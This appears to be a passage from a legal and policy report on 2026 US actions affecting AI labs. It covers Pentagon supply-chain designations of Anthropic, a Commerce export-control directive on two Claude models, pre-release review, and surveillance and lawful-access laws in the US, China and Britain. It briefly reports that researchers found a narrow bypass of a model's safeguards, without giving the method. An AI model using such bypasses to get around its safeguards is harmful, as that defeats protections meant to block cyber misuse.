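The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws, so the government can obey both rulings. The Pentagon may rely on section 4713 to keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. It may not rely on section 3252 or enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies may not carry out the President's order, though they can still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

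The courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin saw punishment for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit saw a buyer rejecting a supplier's terms, even though Hegseth had made both designations on the same day in the same dispute. Each finding applies only to the measures before that court. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had been waiting for the D.C. Circuit's ruling before proceeding with the government's appeal of Lin's March injunction. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin, the Supreme Court will have more reason to take up the question.

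On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but they make the September ruling look less secure than an ordinary panel decision.

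### What other labs accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI, which both parties said included a "safety layer". Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked, and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He was attacking a rival on the day he lost a customer, so his description is weak evidence of the contract's terms. OpenAI's published policy doesn't show what the terms are either, because it leaves national security uses to the company's own approval.

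Google and xAI face the same demand in any new Pentagon contract for AI services, because the January memorandum applies to every vendor. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that he expected little resistance. But he made it during a negotiation, and it doesn't show what each lab has signed. A lab that accepts the clause may still deliver a model trained to refuse some requests, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling the Pentagon could treat those refusals as a supply-chain risk too.

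A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

### Pressure without an order

No law required Anthropic to give the Pentagon Claude without the two restrictions. In the negotiations over GenAI.mil, the company gave up most of its restrictions for the Pentagon before Hegseth made any threats. The Pentagon won those concessions through ordinary purchasing power, and Lin's ruling would not prevent it from using that power again.

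The blacklisting put far more money at stake, because it reached customers other than the government. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. These are a plaintiff's estimates, but the government did not rebut them.

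A designation can also deter customers from uses that it permits. After the September ruling, Blank Rome lawyers advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find stopping easier than proving that no Claude output has entered its work for the Pentagon. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four industry groups argued that the government may not use security findings as a pretext in disputes over commercial terms. A lab that sees what happened to Anthropic might accept the clause in its first negotiation, changing its rules without receiving any order or threat.

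Government pressure has limits when the government also wants the product. In April 2026, while the section 4713 designation was still in force, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

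## What do export controls do to a model offered worldwide?

In February 2026 the US government wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. But in June the Commerce Department ordered a new one, using export control law to keep two newer Claude models from foreigners. It issued the order in a letter to one company.

### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports don't need a license. An exporter needs one if BIS has listed the item and restricts it for the destination, or if the regulations restrict the buyer or the intended use, such as use by certain foreign military intelligence services.

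If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that foreign persons are people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, along with companies incorporated abroad. For example, if a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa opens controlled source code at her desk in a San Francisco lab, the lab has exported the code to Canada. If she later becomes a permanent resident of the United States, giving her access to the same code is no longer an export.

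BIS usually imposes controls by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a license for a particular item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to US firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. A letter is faster than a rule because the public gets no chance to comment. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

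The penalties under the export law are much heavier than those under the Defense Production Act. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work in a program called Project Glasswing.

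At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a license before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. It had about 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

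Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An internet address indicates roughly where a user is, but not whether someone in Ohio is a citizen or a student from Brazil. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. No other country required it to supply the two models, so withdrawing them broke no other country's law.

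A business customer might also be making a deemed export if a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through one of its internal tools or automated agents. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for tools and agents that passed employees' requests on to the two models.

Friendly governments had no exemption. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

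### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Officials feared that foreign adversaries could exploit the weakness to gain access to the cyber abilities the safeguards were meant to block. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House.

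The administration also thought Anthropic had not taken the concern seriously enough, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. News reports based on anonymous sources also suggested that officials worried about a group linked to China, but the government has not confirmed this.

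Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It called the bypass narrow and said other public models could do the same things without one. No tester had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's dangerous abilities. The company argued that probably no lab can yet make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses, so if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no lab could release anything. It relied instead on several layers of defense, including monitoring that depended on a 30-day record of customers' data. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent and fair process.

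Anthropic's technical case rests partly on its own tests, and the company had a commercial interest in the outcome. But Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the original and the later safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has published no evaluation that contradicts this.

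Officials still had reason to be cautious about a model that Anthropic itself considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It is harder to see why they should have restricted access by nationality. A bypass works for anyone who knows it, and the order would have left an American criminal's access alone if Anthropic had been able to carry it out as written. Export law was a poor fit if the aim was to keep an unsafe product off the market until someone fixed it, but the government had no AI statute that allowed a recall.

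### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export law allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

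Neither provision clearly supports an order this broad. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute prescribes for emerging technologies, what evidence he had, and what would make him lift the order. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required.

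A more basic problem for the government is that a person who types a question into Fable 5 may not be receiving an export at all. The user sees the answer but not the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the definition of a deemed export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today, though Congress sometimes legislates to settle doubt about a power an agency already has.

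Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying Claude's abilities this way, so it would have trouble arguing that access transfers nothing of value. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, and the regulations still exclude object code.

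Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority plausible. He has raised the possibility that an answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory avoids the question of whether a user receives the model, because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify controls only on certain answers, and Lutnick had restricted two entire models.

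The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But almost everyone the order affected was an ordinary user, and for them the better reading of the existing rules is that Commerce went too far.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. According to Fortune (2026), co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials, who told the company that the restrictions would end once they had dealt with the security concerns.

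On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, including their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the heavily protected version, remained unavailable, so for a few days only the version with fewer safeguards could be used. The government was relying more on who the users were than on how well the model was protected.

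Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The full terms are not public, but his letter said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement was more specific. Government testers would get early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company would tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

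Anthropic had also trained a new filter with the government's involvement. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic applied this change to Fable 5 everywhere, so a programmer in Madrid got a stricter filter after a dispute between an American company and its own government, even though the usage policy had not changed. Anthropic still used the same safeguards for all Fable 5 users, but the US government now had a say in what those safeguards were.

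Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A lab in that position has reason to consult Commerce before it loosens a safeguard in any country, even where local law allows it.

During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer presumes that this was an effort to comply with the directive. If the controls returned, Anthropic might be able to use this data to cut off only foreigners. That fork by nationality would spare American customers, but it would require the company to ask a great many people for sensitive personal information. It might also make such an order easier to issue and keep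 in force, because most of the people who lost access would be unable to vote in the United States.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that the models and their outputs are "informational materials", which a 1988 amendment to the emergency economic powers law protects from sanctions. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The controls ended a week later, and no ruling on the directive's legality is publicly known. The government could argue that the case is moot because the order is gone, though Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the power to issue another one.

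HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, while its suits over the Pentagon's designations, filed in March, were still going in November. But because Anthropic settled, the government's interpretation of the export law remains untested, and the government may now apply it to other labs.

### A review that labs are free to decline

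On June 2, 2026, ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a framework under which labs can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials and labs would choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* gives the framework's deadline as August 1.

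A lab can formally decline the review, because the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A month before Trump signed it, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the President lacked clear authority to compel such a review. They thought the Defense Production Act was a poor fit because its information-gathering provisions were written for surveys of industrial capacity. They also thought a short voluntary test would still be in the labs' interest, since it could help cities, companies and election offices prepare for a model with new hacking abilities, and would spare the labs the blame for releasing one without warning.

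The June directive made the review look less voluntary. In the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if a lab ignores the path in the order, and that the industry now knows this. Spencer Fane calls the framework "coercive in practice" for this reason, and HSF Kramer sees significant risk in not taking part. The executive order contains no penalty, but Kessler's answer comes close to compulsion, if that includes a threat of state punishment.

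OpenAI had already limited a launch at the government's request. In late June it showed officials its GPT-5.6 model and released it first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". No law required the delay, and no license requirement for GPT-5.6 was publicly known.

A lab that joins the review can still receive an order. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before launch and worked with officials as they developed the executive order, but it received the letter three days after release. A lab may still prefer to take part, because problems are easier to fix before customers depend on a model. But officials who hold both the review and the export power can ask for changes that neither clearly authorizes them to require. Since a lab usually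 ships the same model everywhere, a change made to satisfy them would reach users in every country.

### Rented chips and Chinese algorithms

The US also regulates the chips that labs use to train and run models. Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the rule, Chinese labs could rent such chips abroad without importing them.

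The rule imposes no requirements on a lab's usage policy or its models' behavior. A Chinese lab that trains on rented chips abroad may lose its supplier. An American lab that rents space in the same data center would probably want to know whether the operator has the licenses it needs. The rule also has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because it requires a license for hardware that BIS already controls, so BIS doesn't have to claim that using a computer remotely is itself an export.

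China controls exports of AI technology through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. In August 2020 the commerce and science ministries added algorithms that recommend content by analyzing users' data, and several technologies for speech and human-AI interaction. Under China's technology export regulations, a company transferring a restricted technology abroad needs the commerce authorities' approval before it begins substantive negotiations, and then a license before the contract takes effect. These rules apply whether the company sells the technology, licenses it, or passes it on through technical services. Separately, the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers sensitive items, including dual-use technology, that Chinese companies and citizens provide to foreigners. This is similar to a deemed export rule.

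The ministries changed the catalogue while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. ByteDance said it would follow the new rules, which meant it could not transfer its recommendation algorithm to an American buyer without Beijing's permission. A lab that does research in China could face the same restriction if it tried to transfer a listed technology to a team abroad. The 2020 entries do not clearly cover a foreign user who only sends questions to a Chinese chatbot, because that user doesn't receive the algorithm.

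Chinese labs give away the weights of some of their strongest models. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it planned to release the full weights by July 27, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Beijing could restrict the next release, but it could not recall a published model the way Commerce recalled Fable 5, because users would already have their own copies.

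## What must a lab hand over under intelligence and surveillance laws?

Chinese intelligence agencies can ask Moonshot for anything people type into Kimi when it runs on Moonshot's own servers. US agencies can demand users' chats from OpenAI and Anthropic, regardless of the labs' usage policies.

Four powers in China and the United States matter most. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every company and citizen to help the country's intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers. The FBI can demand basic records about a user with a national security letter. Police and federal agents can get stored chats with an ordinary search warrant.

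| | China's National Intelligence Law | Section 702 | National security letter | Warrant for chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order | Intelligence agencies | The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence | Senior FBI officials | A judge, at the request of police or federal agents |
| Who reviews | No court beforehand | A secret court approves the program yearly, but not each target | No judge beforehand, though the company can go to court | The judge, who must find probable cause |
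| May the company speak? | No | Only by publishing broad numerical ranges | Usually only by publishing ranges | Yes, unless a court forbids it |
| Prompts and answers | Yes | Yes, for foreign targets abroad | No | Yes |
| Safety logs | Yes | Probably, if they contain a target's chats | No | Probably, for the accounts named |
| Weights | Probably | No | No | No |
| Staff help | Yes | Yes, to carry out the collection | Only to find the records | Only to find the records |
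| Penalty | Detention or prosecution for "obstruction" | Contempt of court | Contempt, if a judge enforces the letter | Contempt of court |

The three American powers cover only users and their communications, so an agency cannot use them to obtain a lab's own weights, but the Chinese law has no such limit.

### Must every Chinese company spy on request?

Article 7 of China's intelligence law obliges every organization and citizen to "support, provide assistance, and cooperate in national intelligence work" as the law provides, and to keep what they know of it secret (translation in Hoffman and Kania, 2018, *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*). Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies "request relevant organs, organisations, and citizens provide necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" (Government of Canada, *China's intelligence law and the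 country's future intelligence competitions*). China Justice Observer (2020), a legal information site, uses "may require" instead of "request". The Chinese word, *yaoqiu*, can mean either.

Critics of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, have read these articles to mean that every Chinese firm must spy when the state asks. They can cite the law's broad scope. The duty applies to all organizations, so it covers a chatbot provider however its service is classified. WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* explains that intelligence work can take place at home or abroad and serve almost any national interest. Article 16 also lets officers enter restricted premises, question people, and read or collect relevant files and items. At a lab in China, those files could include safety logs or model weights.

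Legal scholars such as Jeremy Daum and Donald Clarke read Article 7 as a vaguer duty, a general principle of cooperation that leaves it unclear what a company must do when it receives a particular request. The text gives this view some support. The agencies may ask only for "necessary" help and must themselves follow the law. The authorities can detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but WITA notes that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a simple failure to cooperate.

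Huawei defended a much narrower reading and submitted a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to the US Federal Communications Commission, according to the Financial Times. China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, said that companies must help intelligence agencies but that Beijing asks them to obey local law abroad. His statement is weak evidence because it doesn't bind the agencies. Huawei also cited a review by the law firm Clifford Chance as an independent legal opinion, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* notes that the review included a disclaimer saying it was not an opinion on Chinese law.

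On the strict reading, a company can refuse a request only if it has nothing to do with intelligence work or breaks another law. On the vaguer one, it can also ask for a specific legal basis, or argue that the help isn't necessary and offer less. Under either reading, no court would hear its objection before it has to answer. It has even less room in espionage investigations, because under China's 2014 Counterespionage Law, revised in 2023, organizations must provide information honestly and "may not refuse", according to China Justice Observer. The vaguer reading seems closer to the text of the intelligence law, but a lab whose staff and servers are in China would take a serious risk by relying on it.

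There is no publicly known case of Chinese agencies using the law to obtain chats or weights from an AI lab. In 2012, a US congressional investigation of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE found that both would apparently have to cooperate if the state asked, but it did not conclude that any breach had occurred. The National Intelligence Law came five years later, so the worry does not depend on the wording of its Article 7. Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies is also based on what the state could compel.

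A foreign business that worries about this can run a Chinese model's published weights on its own machines. The Chinese lab never receives the prompts, so it has none to hand over.

### How Section 702 works

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, which sets rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The two officials then send providers written directives that compel them to help (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*). The agencies choose the individual targets themselves, who must be reasonably believed to be outside the United States and can't be US citizens or permanent residents. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702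 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Suppose an agency suspects a shipping broker in Jakarta of moving missile parts, and the broker uses an American chatbot to draft letters. If the lab has received a directive, the agency can give the lab the broker's email address and obtain his prompts and the model's answers. No judge considers his case, and the lab is not allowed to tell him.

This example assumes that the law covers the lab. Section 702 applies to "electronic communication service providers", which include services that let users send or receive electronic communications and services that offer the public computer storage or processing. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) notes that the definitions of these two categories come from the 1986 statute that also governs warrants for stored messages. A chatbot appears to provide both services, and a panel of lawyers summarized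 in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably belong in both categories.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a prompt can be a communication even though no person receives it. She points out that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even with only a computer at the other end. She also cites two surveillance lawyers, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the statute's legislative history that a communication can have contents without a second party. Her argument looks strong, although the courts had had little chance to apply the definitions to AI companies when she wrote in March 2026.

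### The wider definition of 2024

In April 2024 Congress extended the law to any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). It made exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

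The surveillance court had held that one type of provider fell outside the old definition. The government kept the type secret, but the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, cites a New York Times report that it was a data center for cloud computing. Garland (2024), then Attorney General, called the change a narrowly tailored technical amendment. The Hill's *DOJ courts Senate on warrantless spy bill ahead of looming deadline* reported that his department promised to use the wider definition only for the type of provider in the court case. A statement in the Congressional Record (2024) calls the number of companies the government had in mind "extremely small".

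The Brennan Center replied that Congress had written a very broad rule for a narrow problem. This criticism is reasonable, because a later administration could abandon the promise without changing the law. The Record reported that the Senate Intelligence Committee voted unanimously for a narrower definition in 2024. S. 3893, a bill in the current Congress, would also narrow it.

The change probably makes little difference to a lab's own chatbot, which the older categories already seem to cover. It matters more to companies that only rent out buildings and equipment. If such a company hosts a lab's servers, the government might direct the company to help with collection, and the lab might never learn of it.

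### Section 702 has lapsed, but collection continues

Congress let Section 702 expire on June 12, 2026. Directives already in force remain binding until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, and providers are still protected from lawsuits for obeying them. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

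Some lawmakers feared that providers would stop cooperating after Section 702 lapsed. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that people on all sides of the debate expected a legal challenge to fail. A provider can contest a directive before the surveillance court, but the government can ask the same court to enforce it and to hold the company in contempt if it refuses. Such a dispute arose under the temporary law that came before Section 702. After that law expired in February 2008, the court held that its directives still bound a company that had resisted. Documents released in 2014 identified the company as Yahoo and showed that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

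As of November 18, 2026, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to renew Section 702 in the annual defense bill, which may also extend the Defense Production Act. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress takes office, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups opposed adding the renewal to the defense bill at that late stage.

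The groups also want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' private communications. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. A warrant rule would not protect the broker in Jakarta, because it would apply only to searches for Americans. He would gain more if Congress let the power expire. After March, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was an agent of a foreign power.

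### National security letters

A senior FBI official can sign a national security letter without a judge's approval when the records sought are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. Anthropic describes the letters as requests for limited information about a user's identity. They don't cover prompts, answers, or a lab's weights and safety logs.

The FBI can forbid the company to reveal a letter by certifying that disclosure could do certain kinds of harm, such as endangering national security. The company may still consult a lawyer and ask a court to review the letter or the ban on revealing it. If the company ignores the letter, the government can ask a court to order it to comply.

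The statute on national security letters, 18 U.S.C. 2709, names providers of communication services but not providers of remote storage and processing. A lab classed only as a storage and processing provider could therefore argue that the FBI had no power to send it one. That argument would probably fail if courts accepted that a chatbot is also a communication service.

### The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

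The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars providers from disclosing the contents of users' communications, but investigators can obtain them with a warrant. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* discusses how the act applies to generative AI. The CLOUD Act of 2018 extends US orders to data that a provider keeps abroad.

The first publicly known warrant for ChatGPT prompts dates from 2025. An agent of Homeland Security Investigations in Maine did not know who the suspect was, but had one of the suspect's prompts and ChatGPT's answer. The warrant required OpenAI to find the account. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because investigators start from what somebody typed and work back to the person. The agent applied under the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn takes this as a sign that the government thinks the Act covers OpenAI, though she admits that the agent may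 just have copied his usual template.

The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. In that case, the FBI already knew whose account it wanted.

Both warrants concerned one suspect. Privacy advocates worry more about a warrant for every user who asked a certain question, such as how to get an abortion in a state that bans it. No such warrant to an AI lab is publicly known, but OpenAI could probably comply with one, since it could search its records for a single exchange. OpenAI (2026) requires US authorities to get a warrant for content and to identify the accounts unambiguously. It tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids this or the case is exceptional. A request for everyone who typed a certain sentence would not meet the requirement to identify accounts, but that requirement is only company policy, and a judge might order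 OpenAI to comply anyway.

Google faced this problem with geofence warrants, which police use to identify every phone that was near a crime scene. After Google began to comply, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. The company eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

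OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. Content means prompts, answers and files, while account data means details such as names, email addresses and payments.

| Lab and period | Requests for content | Requests for account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
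| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

According to the newest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company received about 11 times as many requests for content in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024, when it counted 13. That is still very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, affecting 84 accounts.

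Anthropic received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it provided data for both content requests, which covered eight accounts, but for only seven of the 20 requests for account data. The report for the second half was still the newest listed on its transparency page on July 23, 2026.

These counts leave out national security letters and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, because US law lets companies report those only in ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic, whose figures are subject to a one-year delay, reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024. Since both ranges start at zero, they don't show whether either lab has ever received a Section 702 directive. But at most 249 OpenAI accounts were affected in those six months, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of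 people the agencies target under Section 702.

Neither lab's report mentions a demand for weights.

A lab can't hand over chats it hasn't kept, but it would find it harder than Google did to stop keeping records, because its safeguards depend partly on them. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and its monitoring of Fable 5 relied on a 30-day record of customers' data. A judge can order Anthropic to produce such records while they exist.

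## Can a lawful-access order make a lab change its product?

Some governments can order a company to build or maintain the means of obtaining data it could not otherwise provide, as well as to hand over data it already has. British and Australian statutes expressly allow this, and India has a very broadly worded requirement that companies give technical assistance. The US government sought a similar result under a 1789 law but gave up before any appeals court ruled. These laws could probably make a lab pass on a suspect's chats as he types them, but they give much less support to an order to change what the model tells him.

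### Britain's technical capability notices

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help carry out warrants. The legal scholars Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice doesn't itself authorize surveillance.

The Home Secretary must conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who oversee surveillance, must approve it. The commissioner reviews the decision as a court would on judicial review, without deciding the matter afresh. Before giving the notice, the Home Secretary must also consult the company and consider how many users the service has, whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost. The notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds to it.

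*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* list what a notice can require. A company may have to start intercepting a user's communications within one working day of receiving a warrant and pass them on in near real time. It may also have to remove encryption that it applied itself, where reasonably practicable. The government can't require a company to be able to intercept more than 1 in 10,000 of a service's British users at once, so a chatbot with 20 million users in Britain would need capacity for at most 2,000. The regulations exempt services with 10,000 users or fewer from the interception duties.

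A chatbot probably falls under the Act. Part 9 covers services that help people create, manage or store communications, and it defines a communication to include signals between a person and a thing. British officials therefore avoid the American dispute over whether a prompt counts as a communication.

The British government can send a technical capability notice to a company outside Britain and require it to act abroad. It can ask a British court to enforce the notice against a foreign company if the notice concerns interception or communications data, such as records of who contacted whom and when. It can't do so if the notice concerns equipment interference, the British legal term for hacking. Under section 255, a company that receives any technical capability notice may not reveal the notice's existence without the Home Secretary's permission.

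The government can also use a technical capability notice to make a company report planned product changes and new services. In 2024 Parliament added a separate notification notice for companies that have already helped with a warrant or similar order. This notice doesn't need a judge's approval. In its response to a consultation on the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the Home Office explained that it wanted to prepare for multinational companies introducing technology that prevents lawful access.

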